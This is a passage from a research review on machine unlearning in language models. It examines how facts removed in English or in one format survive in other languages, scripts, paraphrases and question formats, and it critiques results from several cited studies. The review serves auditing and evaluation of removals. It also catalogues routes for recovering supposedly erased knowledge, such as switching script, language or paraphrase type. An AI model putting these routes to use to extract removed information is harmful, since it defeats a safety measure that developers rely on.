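Each name and town should occur together equally often in the prose and the tables, for example 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Matching the number of tokens would favour tables, which need fewer words per fact. The examples also have to be equally varied. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on the same sentence scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict, and training on varied examples cut this gap to 3 to 4 points. If the prose group had a hundred wordings and the table group a hundred copies of one row, the experiment would measure the effect of variety. The tables should differ in their column order, headings and neighbouring rows. The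 prose could follow *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents invented facts in the style of various web documents.

One version of the experiment would train a single model on all the groups, since a real corpus also mixes formats. The model might then learn from the prose group how to answer questions about people it has seen only in JSON. A second version would train a separate model on each format, to measure how much of the recall depends on also training on the prose group. Repeat runs should assign each set of people to a different format, in case some names are easier to learn than others.

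The researchers would then ask "Where was this person born?" in several wordings, first without practice and then after fine-tuning on questions about other people. With $a$ for the share of right answers in each group, recall relative to prose is

$$\frac{a_{\text{format}}-a_{\text{never stated}}}{a_{\text{prose}}-a_{\text{never stated}}}$$

If the prose group scored 80.5%, the JSON group 40.5% and the never-stated group 0.5%, the result would be (40.5 − 0.5)/(80.5 − 0.5), or 0.5. With 1,000 people in a group, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even modest differences between formats would be detectable.

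Each group also needs a test in its own format, such as completing the JSON record after `"birthplace":`. As with triples, a model that passes this test but fails the prose questions has still stored the towns. If it fails both, it probably never learned them, and an auditor could give that format a lower priority in the search. For the table with the distant heading, the model should also be asked which towns the person has any connection with, because it may have learned the town but not how the person is related to it.

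## What unlearning in one language leaves in the others

Filtering can't remove a fact that a model has already learned, such as where Nora Velling was born. Its developer can still make it unlearn the birthplace, most likely with English questions. How much of the fact then remains in Russian depends heavily on how the model learned it. If the model learned it in only one language, unlearning it in that language usually removes most of it from the others too. Far more remains in the other languages if the model learned the fact separately in several.

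### Early experiments with real sentences and false news

In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made BLOOM, an open multilingual model, unlearn English sentences. On translations of the same sentences, the model's top guess for the next token was still right almost as often as before.

That is weaker evidence of survival than it seems. The sentences came from a translation benchmark, and before unlearning, the larger of the two BLOOM models correctly predicted 35.8% of the English tokens in the forget set and 36.6% in similar sentences outside it. Nothing suggests that it had memorised the forget set, so the experiment shows only that making an English sentence less likely has little effect on the likelihood of its translation.

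Choi and colleagues also unlearned 32 real facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, using a randomly chosen language for each example. In the same model, correct answers fell from 50.0% to 19.8% in English and from 24.4% to 6.3% in five other major languages, while accuracy on other facts held steady. Unlearning can therefore work in many languages when the forget set includes them. The study had no model trained without the facts for comparison, so we don't know how low the scores should have fallen.

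Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, controlled what the model learned by inserting false claims into 100 news stories. They translated the false articles into eight languages, kept the true articles in English, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B for each language. A ninth copy got the false articles in English. They then asked, in all nine languages, 100 questions about the false claims. A model trained only on the true articles almost never answered with a false claim.

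When the question was in the language of the false articles, at least 60 of the 100 answers contained the claim. English questions produced at least 20, even though the claims had never appeared in English. The paper gives this minimum of 20 for every source language, but it also reports at most 11 for Hausa claims when the questions were in other languages, and the two figures can't both be right. This experiment comes close to testing the English-only filter, and the filter does badly. The questions made the claims easier to elicit, because they mentioned a "controversial discovery" and asked what it was. But the model trained on true articles was asked the same questions and didn't produce the claims.

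Next they unlearned the claims by gradient difference, using newly written articles. With false articles in English, English unlearning removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the false articles were in another language, the results depended on the language of the forget set:

| Language of the forget set | English questions | Questions in the language of the false articles | Questions in other high-resource languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
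|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| Same as the false articles | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages, such as Spanish and Hindi | +30% | not given separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the language of the false articles | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

The high-resource languages, meaning those with a lot of training text, were German, French, Chinese and Russian, and the low-resource ones were Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. The model trained on true articles scored close to zero, so a fall of 55% means a residual access of roughly 0.45, measured by answers. More English training didn't reduce this residual access further. A developer who tested only in English would have seen a fall of 90% and might have stopped there.

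Lu and Koehn interpret the rises as false information pushed into other languages. But they counted the claim regardless of which language the model replied in, so another explanation is possible. Before unlearning, the models often replied in English or in the language of the false articles instead of the language of the question. Unlearning may have changed the language of the reply, which could raise the count without changing the information stored in the model.

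The mixed forget set has to include the language the claims came from. Lu and Koehn report that it can also contain other languages, as long as English is one of them, so a developer who isn't sure of the source language can include several candidates. They suggest identifying the source by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, with 1 being perfect. The model trained on false Armenian articles had a perplexity of 1.09 on them, compared with 3.43 for the original model, and no other language came near that. For Velling, an auditor could compare translations of a known article in the same way, but the signal would be much weaker for a single sentence.

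### One fact learned in ten languages

In Lu and Koehn's experiment, each claim had a single source language. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained the model on every fact in every test language. They translated TOFU into nine languages, fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B on all ten versions together, and then had the model unlearn two authors in one language at a time. They used gradient difference, NPO, and a version of gradient difference with a KL term, which penalises changes in the model's predictions on retained text.

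They report the likelihood of the right answers before unlearning, after it and in a reference model, which is enough to calculate residual access. After unlearning in English, it was:

| Tested in | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Indonesian | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Korean | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
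| Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Farsi | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the language it is done in. That is fair for NPO, which left an average of 0.84 in the nine other languages, but too strong for gradient difference, which left 0.49 and removed most of the French. Part of the gap between methods comes from stopping each one after five passes over the forget set, when NPO still had 18% left in English itself and the other two had gone past the reference.

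The researchers also emphasise that transfer between two languages can be stronger in one direction. Their tables support this less firmly than their examples do:

| Unlearned in → tested in | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Russian → English | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Farsi → Arabic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Arabic → Farsi | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
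| English → French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| French → English | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The difference between English and Russian is large with the KL term, small without it and absent with NPO. Farsi and Arabic differ in the same direction under all three methods. With the KL term, unlearning in Arabic cut the likelihood of the correct Farsi answers by more than half, although Farashah and colleagues call the effect marginal. In their French example, a question about a literary prize, the model unlearned in English still answered correctly in French, while the model unlearned in French failed in both languages. On average, though, unlearning in English with gradient difference removed more in French than unlearning in French removed in English. With only two authors and 40 questions, small differences mean little.

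Stereotypes behaved very differently from facts. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions, such as which nationality a wealthy person has, where one option was the stereotype and another was "Unknown". After they trained the model in English to prefer "Unknown" to the stereotype, stereotyped answers fell substantially in all ten languages, probably because the habit of choosing "Unknown" for questions of this kind works in every language. Removing a birthplace instead requires the model to lose a specific link between a name and a town, so an auditor shouldn't expect success with stereotypes to carry over to facts.

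### 174 languages and scripts

Skow and colleagues built the broadest test, which they call the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor. It covers 174 language-script pairs, 101 of them low-resource, and counts a language written in two alphabets twice. They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models that had each learned the facts in only one language, and trained a reference model for each. Then they ran unlearning on each model in its training language, using SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU.

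Each run stopped once 5% or less of the original gap remained in the training language. This avoids the problem with the ten-language comparison, where one method had produced less unlearning than the others.

Before unlearning, the facts had spread only partly to other languages. Fine-tuning raised the average likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. That last gain ranged from 0.14 for Tiny Aya to 0.03 for Llama.

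The 0.47 may overstate how well the models understood the foreign questions. The scoring feeds the model the right answer word by word, and once it has the first few words of a sentence it learned in training, it may be able to continue the sentence regardless of the question. Still, the large difference between 0.47 and 0.09 suggests that much of what the models learned was tied to the language of the answer.

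Unlearning gave these averages:

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed on the trained route | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed when only the question's language changes | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed when both languages change | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

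If a developer unlearns Velling's birthplace in English, a Russian question that asks for an English answer should recover little of it. A Russian question that asks for a Russian answer is more likely to recover it. RMU looks perfect when tested on the route used in training, but in the worst language it left three quarters of the original gap.

### Removal above 100%

Removal is 1 minus residual access, so the 110.5% removal for gradient difference means that residual access was negative. On average, the unlearned models gave the right answer a lower likelihood than the reference models did.

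Small gaps exaggerate such results. Outside the training language, the models had gained only 0.09 in likelihood on average, and with a gap of 0.05, ending just 0.005 below the reference counts as 110% removal. Averages also hide languages that fall short, because others overshoot. Gradient difference averaged 110.5% when both languages changed, yet nearly three in ten of the other languages had less than 90% removed. An auditor should therefore give the worst languages more weight than the average.

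The language that keeps the most access to the removed knowledge depends on the unlearning method. Skow and colleagues identified this language in each of 70 models. After RMU, it was Russian in 27 models and English in 10. After SimNPO, no language ranked first in more than five models, and the most frequent were Kannada, North Levantine Arabic and Kamba, a language of Kenya. After gradient difference, 12 models had no language above the reference. Testing only a fixed list of supposedly difficult languages could therefore miss the one with the most remaining access.

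They also found that the languages that gained most from learning tended to lose most in unlearning. This is partly because both changes are calculated from the likelihood after fine-tuning. The language that loses most can still have the highest likelihood after unlearning. For example, a fall from 0.70 to 0.30 is larger than a fall from 0.20 to 0.10, but it leaves a higher likelihood.

### Facts learned in six languages

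In all the results above from Skow and colleagues, the model had learned the facts in one language. To prepare for COVER, their method for choosing which languages to unlearn in, they also trained nine models on the same facts in six languages at once. They then used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in a single language and measured residual access in the other five.

Averaged over the six possible choices of language, unlearning in one language left 72% to 88% of the gap, depending on the model and the set of languages. English was the best choice for eight of the nine models, but still left 64% to 77% of the gap. When the models wrote their own answers after English-only unlearning, 55% of the answers revealed the fact in full.

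With the same method and stopping rule, models that had learned the facts in one language kept an average of only 18% in other languages. The two figures don't cover the same languages, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A model that has read only English text about Velling must use what it learned in English to answer a Russian question, so weakening that also weakens the Russian answer. A model that has also trained on Russian text about Velling can draw on what it learned in Russian, which English unlearning may hardly affect.

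### The same language in another script

Hindi speakers often write their language in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, its usual script. This let Skow and colleagues change the script of a question while keeping its language, meaning and answer the same. They unlearned facts using romanised Hindi questions with answers in Devanagari, then asked questions in both scripts.

In one example, the question was which genre an invented author called Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. Asked in Latin letters, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. Asked in Devanagari, it went only from 0.984 to 0.955. They don't give the reference model's value for this question, but if it were 0.10, residual access in Devanagari would be

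$$\frac{0.955-0.10}{0.984-0.10}=\frac{0.855}{0.884}\approx 0.97$$

Unlearning removed the answer completely in one script and left about 97% of the gap in the other.

The average over 318 facts shows the same pattern as the single question. In 16 runs with two models, unlearning suppressed the answers much more when the test question was in the same script as the forget set. The difference in log-likelihood was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, making the probabilities about 420 and 3,900 times lower. All the runs stopped after 100 training steps, not at an equal level of forgetting. Even so, an auditor who tests Russian only in Cyrillic or only in Latin letters misses one of the two scripts Russian speakers might use to type the question.

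### Passing in Spanish and failing in Hindi

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that passing a benchmark in one form doesn't show that the information is inaccessible. They base this on results from a version of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese in both native and Latin script. They used their own method, UNLEARN, which estimates the part of the model's weights that carries the unwanted knowledge and subtracts it.

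They measured forget quality and counted any p-value above 0.1 as a pass. After unlearning in English, the results were as follows:

| Tested in | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Hindi, Latin script | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| Chinese, Latin script | – | 0.0005 | 0.153 |
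| Chinese, native script | – | below 0.0001 | 0.046 |

Unlearning in native-script Hindi passed in Hindi but failed in English, Spanish and Italian on both models that supported it. Unlearning in romanised Hindi narrowly passed in English, at 0.112 on Llama 3 and 0.134 on Aya 23. The facts and the language were the same, so whether the removal reached English seems to have depended on the script. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), suggests that such asymmetries arise when a model's internal versions of a fact in two languages overlap only partly.

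A failed test here doesn't prove that the facts survived, because the test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage. After English unlearning, Llama 3's utility score fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in native-script Hindi, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 in English. Mixtral's score in native-script Chinese was already 0.05 before unlearning, so its failure there is almost no evidence about forgetting. The cut-off also treats very different results as equal. Llama 3's p-value in Hindi rose from about $10^{-16}$ before unlearning to 0.040 afterwards, but both count as failures. The study is good evidence that a pass in English doesn't guarantee a pass elsewhere, but it can't show how much of a fact remains.

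### What predicts transfer

The studies disagree about how much the amount of training text in a language matters. Lu and Koehn found that English unlearning worked well for high-resource languages and poorly for low-resource ones. Farashah and colleagues did not find this pattern. This could be because their least-resourced languages were Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, which all have far more text than Hausa or Javanese. Among the 174 pairs that Skow and colleagues tested, most of the hardest cases were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese were often among the hardest cases too, so a large amount of training text doesn't guarantee that a removal reaches a language.

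Language family is a poor guide to how well unlearning carries over to other languages. Korean is unrelated to English, while Hindi and Farsi are distant relatives, yet after English unlearning by gradient difference the model kept only 0.24 in Korean, compared with 0.68 in Farsi and 0.82 in Hindi. Lu and Koehn tried unlearning in a close relative of the language of the false articles. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers in German, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually understand each other in everyday speech, but the two languages use different scripts, whereas German and Dutch share one.

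Farashah and colleagues found that similarity in grammar predicted transfer better than similarity in sounds. The correlation between grammatical distance and how much remained was 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. It also fails to predict the result for Korean, whose grammar is very unlike that of English.

Script is the best-supported explanation, because the Hindi experiments changed only the script. It also fits the ten-language results fairly well. After English unlearning by gradient difference, residual access was 0.16 in French and 0.23 in unrelated Indonesian, both written in Latin letters, and averaged 0.58 in the seven languages with other scripts. Korean is again the exception. Names that look the same in both languages are a plausible reason for the effect of script, as they are for transfer in learning.

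None of these properties seems to matter as much as the languages in which the model learned the fact:

| Study and method | Facts learned in | Unlearned in | Left in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Koehn, gradient difference | English | English | 6% |
| Skow and colleagues, SimNPO | one language | the same language | 18% |
| Lu and Koehn, gradient difference | one language other than English | English | 45% in the language of learning |
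| Farashah and colleagues, gradient difference | ten languages | English | 49% |
| Skow and colleagues, SimNPO | six languages | one of the six | 72–88% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Lu and Koehn counted answers that contained a claim, in any language, while the others measured the likelihood of a fixed answer in the language of the question. A count can reach zero while the likelihood is still well above the reference, because the right answer drops out of the count once it is no longer the model's first choice. So some of the difference between 6% and 18% may come from the metric.

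The unlearning method also affects transfer, even when forgetting in the source language is equal, as the results for gradient difference and RMU in the Tensor show. Farashah and colleagues describe transfer as largely independent of method because the patterns across language pairs correlate at 0.77 to 0.92 between methods. That correlation measures whether the same pairs transfer well and ignores the overall amount of transfer, which differed greatly between NPO and gradient difference.

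Almost all of this evidence comes from invented facts that models learned in a few passes of fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues used real facts, but in small, older models and without a reference. A well-known real fact usually appears in many languages in a model's main training data, often thousands of times, so it is more like the facts learned in six or ten languages than those learned in one. Velling's birthplace is stated in both English and Russian, so an auditor should expect English-only unlearning to leave much of it in Russian until a test shows otherwise.

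## What unlearning on one format leaves in the others

Suppose the developer ignores Russian and only wants to remove Nora Velling's birthplace in English. The forget set holds questions such as "Where was Nora Velling born?", and after unlearning the model no longer answers them. A user can still ask it to fill the blank in "Nora Velling was born in ____", choose from four towns, or spell the name one letter at a time. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues rewrote TOFU's question-answer pairs in other formats to test unlearning more broadly. The practice has spread slowly, and seven of the 14 unlearning benchmarks listed in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) test with a single format.

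### Four formats for the same facts

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built a benchmark called ORT around 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King. Models know about these people from their ordinary training, so nobody has to teach them the facts first. ORT asks about each person in four formats:

- a plain question
- a sentence with a blank, such as "Stephen Edwin King (born September 21, 1947) is an American ____"
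- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter such as A
- a question that the model must answer character by character

The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the blanks, and the character-by-character questions cover the same facts as the plain ones, so comparisons within these two pairs are the fairest.

The researchers unlearned 100 of the people, one at a time, from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For gradient ascent and NPO they used ordinary prose about the person. For the two methods that teach the model to refuse, they used question-answer pairs. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, both for the unlearned person and for facts the model should have kept. These are the results for Llama 3, with the fall on the unlearned facts first and the fall on the retained facts second:

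| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% / 8% | 49% / 21% | 20% / 8% | 15% / 4% |
| NPO | 47% / 6% | 53% / 21% | 20% / 7% | 17% / 5% |
| Training on "I don't know" | 58% / 48% | 34% / 29% | 6% / 5% | 19% / 14% |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 49% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 4% / 1% | 12% / 6% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that all four methods depend heavily on format. Training on "I don't know" mostly taught the model to refuse questions, whoever they were about. Its effect on plain questions was 58%, but it also cut the answers to plain questions that the model was meant to retain by 48%. On multiple choice its effect fell to 6%, apparently the largest drop of the four. This drop doesn't show that a fact survived successful removal, because the training had removed little that was specific to that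 person.

Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the retained answers much less, and their results are better evidence that unlearning depends on format. NPO's effect fell from 53% on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20% on multiple-choice questions about the same facts, and from 47% on plain questions to 17% when the model had to answer character by character.

ORT used only one kind of training text for each method, so its results can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the method. Separating them would require running gradient ascent on both prose and question-answer pairs. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trained its comparison methods on both the raw text and a question-and-answer version, but it reports only the better result for each method. It also tested both question answering and text completion, and it too reports that earlier methods don't hold up across tasks.

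### Unlearning words instead of facts

Ye and colleagues explain the drop for gradient ascent and NPO by the fact that both methods lower the probability of the specific tokens in the forget text. If that text says King was born in 1947, training makes "1947" less likely after his name, so the model is less likely to give that answer to a plain question or a fill-in-the-blank prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to produce "A", which training did not make less likely. Spelling out an answer also avoids the suppressed tokens, because a model usually writes a familiar word as one or a few tokens but has to use different ones for the separate letters.

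Multiple choice is a poor test of this explanation because the right answer appears in the question. The model only has to recognise it, and Krishnan and colleagues found with capitals that recognition can survive when recall gets worse.

Character-by-character questions avoid this problem, and their results support the token explanation on Llama 3 but not on Mistral. On Mistral, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%, compared with 53% for answers to plain questions. But it also cut the probability of spelled-out answers about *retained* facts by 72%, so Mistral had probably just become bad at spelling things out, as Ye and colleagues also suspect. Only the Llama 3 results are therefore clean evidence for the token explanation.

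### The same scientific claims in new questions

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether unlearning some questions about a claim also affects other questions about it. They took computer science and medicine papers from Dolma, and a set of papers that journals later retracted. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions for each, two in each of four formats. The formats were multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank with two possible answers given, and assertion-reason. In an assertion-reason question, the model judges a statement and a reason, and decides whether the reason explains the statement.

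The researchers split the questions into two sets that cover the same claims, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. Before unlearning, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct got 94.2% of the first computer-science set and 89.2% of the second exactly right. After unlearning the first set with gradient difference, it got 58.2% of that set and 88.2% of the second, so unlearning barely affected its answers to other questions about the same claims.

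The share of wrong answers varied greatly by format. NPO and SimNPO had an added retain term here:

| Format | Gradient difference: unlearned / new questions | NPO: unlearned / new questions | SimNPO: unlearned / new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2% / 6.5% | 5.1% / 3.6% | 9.4% / 5.1% |
| True/false | 67.3% / 0.0% | 34.7% / 1.0% | 37.6% / 0.0% |
| Blank | 38.6% / 17.3% | 19.7% / 27.6% | 26.0% / 26.0% |
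| Assertion-reason | 50.6% / 17.6% | 18.8% / 8.8% | 45.3% / 8.8% |

Paul and colleagues interpret this as stronger forgetting on true/false and assertion-reason questions, and suggest that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions resist unlearning because they need deeper understanding. The results don't support this interpretation well. A model that had forgotten the claims would guess and get about half the true/false questions wrong in both sets. This one got 67.3% wrong in one set and none of 101 wrong in the other.

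A more likely explanation is that the model learned to answer "False". The paper prints the full set of questions for two claims, and in both sets the answer to the first true/false question is "True" and the answer to the second is "False". If the researchers split every pair in that order, a model that leans towards "False" would fail the first set and pass the second without forgetting anything. The model can't have leaned that way in general, though, because it got only 17.8% of the true/false questions about other papers wrong.

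The assertion-reason scores have a different problem. After gradient difference, the model got 61.8% of the *retained* assertion-reason questions about the same papers wrong, compared with 50.6% of the unlearned ones. Paul and colleagues found that it often judged both the statement and the reason correctly and failed only on whether the reason explained the statement. Such errors are weak evidence of whether the model still holds the claim.

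Measuring loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, avoids counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Gradient difference raised the loss by 2.89 on the unlearned computer-science questions and by 0.57 on the new ones. The gap was larger for medical claims (7.84 versus 0.36) and for claims from retracted papers (3.53 versus 0.15). A habit of answering "False" would also inflate these gaps, but it probably can't explain all of them, because unlearned multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions also had more errors than new ones.

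The paper generally concludes that forgetting hardly spreads to new questions, but one of its own results is an exception. NPO with a retain term, applied to Llama 3 8B on the first set of medical questions, cut exact answers from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the new questions. But 15.4% is well below what guessing among the printed options should give, so the model had probably learned to avoid the right options or to answer in some other form. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%.

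In a smaller trial, the researchers wrote 50 open-ended questions about the computer-science claims and tested OLMo on them after unlearning with gradient difference. The average loss on the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so unlearning on structured questions affected open-ended ones to some degree. The researchers give no figure for open-ended questions about retained claims, which would show how much of the rise was general damage.

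Forgetting spread to the second set more often for papers with few citations. Paul and colleagues suspect that the model has learned the claims of much-cited papers more firmly because other texts repeat them. This fits what Krishnan and colleagues found about frequent facts. The comparison is imperfect, because a paper with more questions has more chances of an error in both sets.

### Twenty-five kinds of paraphrase

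Rewording a question can be enough to recover a removed fact, without switching to a fill-in-the-blank format. For the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword each of TOFU's 4,000 questions in up to 25 ways, using a published classification of paraphrases. One of the 25 leaves the wording unchanged as a control. Others change the voice from active to passive, swap in a synonym, reorder the words or turn the question into a request. Not every change suits every question, so the process produced 52,916 paraphrases.

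After unlearning, the likelihood of the right answer can vary with the wording of the prompt. It was 0.827 when the researchers wrote "Tell me the full name of the author" born in Baku on a given date, and 0.621 when they asked "What is the full name".

To rank the types, they took questions that two types had in common and counted which wording gave the right answer a higher likelihood. They did this before and after unlearning with SimNPO. A type that does no better than its rivals wins half the time:

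| Type of paraphrase | Questions | Wins before unlearning | Wins after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb (such as "can" or "might") | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Changed subordinate clauses | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Changed sentence type (such as question to command) | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonym | 91 | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym that fits the context | 92 | 53.0% | 45.7% |
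| Changed sentence or discourse structure | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| One word for several, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Active or passive voice | 26 | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Changed word order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Skow and colleagues report that modal-verb paraphrases give the most access to the facts after unlearning. This holds in all three model families, but these paraphrases also ranked first before unlearning, by a wider margin. The questions may have been easier for the models, and there were only 28 of them.

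The change between the two columns is more informative. All five types that rearrange the sentence won more often after unlearning than before, while both synonym types won less often. The changes are only 4 to 7 points, on small numbers of questions, but they suggest that rearranging a sentence gets around SimNPO better than replacing a word does. An auditor who makes test questions by swapping in synonyms might therefore pick the least revealing kind of paraphrase.

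### Whether some formats are just easier to guess

A model can do better on multiple choice than on plain questions without knowing more. With four options, a model that has lost the fact should still give the right one a probability of about 25%. A fill-in-the-blank prompt can also contain clues. The one about Stephen King includes his full name, birth date and nationality, and "author" is a reasonable guess for a well-known American.

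ORT's percentages measure the fall from the original score towards zero, which is too low an end point for multiple choice. On Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice score from 71.5% to 57.2%, a fall of 20%. If every question has four options and the end point is 25%, the share removed becomes

$$\frac{71.5-57.2}{71.5-25}=\frac{14.3}{46.5}\approx 31\%$$

This is closer to the 49% for the blanks. The two figures would match if a model without the facts could never guess a blank but picked the right option 42% of the time. That rate is plausible for questions about famous people when the wrong options are easy to rule out. If the model could also guess some blanks, the rate would have to be higher than 42% for the figures to match.

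Ye and colleagues also tested their own method, which makes the model treat one person as another, for instance King as Donald Trump. It doesn't target any particular answer word or question format, yet it too lowered fill-in-the-blank scores by 60% and multiple-choice scores by only 25%. Incomplete unlearning may explain some of this gap, but a gap would also be expected if multiple-choice scores can't fall very far.

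Only a reference model that was never trained on the facts can show how much is guessing. Neither ORT nor the study of scientific claims has one, because both test facts from a model's main training. ORT's retained facts reveal general damage, but they can't show how well a model would guess about King if it had never been trained on text about him.

Paul and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They compared their questions with 97 drawn from papers published in 2025, too late to be in Dolma. OLMo's average loss was 0.24 on the benchmark questions and 3.88 on the newer ones, so it seems to have done little guessing at the start. But they had kept only benchmark questions that OLMo answered well, and they don't say whether they filtered the newer ones the same way. The percentage of newer questions that OLMo answered correctly in each format would have given a rough baseline for guessing.

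Correcting for guessing is much easier when the questions are about invented people. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, ten for each, and uses them with Phi-1.5. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and can't have read about these authors, so its score before fine-tuning would show how well a model can do by guessing in this format.

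Of the studies in this section, the Tensor comes closest to a full correction. It has the reference models but ranks paraphrases by raw likelihood, so the ranking can't separate wordings that unlearning missed from wordings that make the fact easier to guess. Skow and colleagues could calculate residual access for each type of paraphrase from the models they already have.

### Triples, tables and code

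None of the 14 benchmarks in the survey requires a model to complete a triple, a table row or a piece of code. They use short answers, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank questions and text continuation. PISTOL builds its data from graphs, which link entities much as triples do, but it still tests with short questions. The list is from October 2025, so a newer benchmark may have filled this gap, but ORT, the study of scientific claims and the Tensor do not. It is therefore an open question whether Velling's birthplace would survive in a dictionary after unlearning on English prose.

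The token explanation gives some reason to expect unlearning on prose to carry over partly to code and structured data. To complete a dictionary entry ending in `"birthplace":`, the model has to produce "Gdynia", the same word that gradient ascent or NPO has made less likely after Velling's name. On Llama 3, the effects of both methods carried over well from prose to questions and blanks, which also require the original word. A database that stores the town as a code number would be more like multiple choice, because the model would have to produce a token that wasn't in the forget text. Training on "I don't know" looks least promising, since a half-finished line of code has no natural place for a refusal.

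These predictions extend results about questions to a very different kind of text, so they are too uncertain to rely on for a real removal. Testing them requires a model that could complete the record before unlearning. Otherwise, a failure afterwards might come only from the unfamiliar form of the request. It also requires a reference model trained on other people's records but not Velling's, to measure how often a model would guess "Gdynia" anyway.

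## Where a model keeps a fact across languages, and how far a local change reaches

How well a model still recalls Nora Velling's birthplace in Russian after unlearning it in English depends partly on how it stores the fact. There is evidence for two kinds of storage. English and Russian questions may draw on a single stored link between Velling and Gdynia, so weakening that link affects both. Or the model may have learned a separate link in each language, in which case English unlearning is unlikely to change the Russian one much.

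### The three stages

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each computing new vectors from those of the layer below. In a widely used account, the early layers process the input language, the middle layers use a representation largely shared across languages, and the late layers produce the output language. The vectors for "Where was Nora Velling born?" and its Russian translation would start out very different, become similar in the middle layers, and diverge again in the late layers, before the model outputs "Gdynia" or "Гдыня".

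*When Meanings Meet* (2026) credits this picture to several groups, including Wendler and colleagues. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler's group read off the word that each layer of Llama 2 would have produced if it had been the last. With prompts in other languages, the middle layers often favoured the English version of the right word, and the late layers then switched to the right language. The semantic hub hypothesis, also from 2024, extends the idea of a shared middle stage to other kinds of input, including code. If that is true of facts, a Python dictionary and an English question could lead to the same stored birthplace. The tests described here don't check this, because they all use ordinary language.

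Several newer studies looked for the shared middle by comparing internal activity. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) measured how much sentences and their translations share nearest neighbours in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. The similarity peaked in the middle layers for English paired with Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) followed the internal steps of Llama 3.2 1B on tasks such as translating "flower" and found the same three stages.

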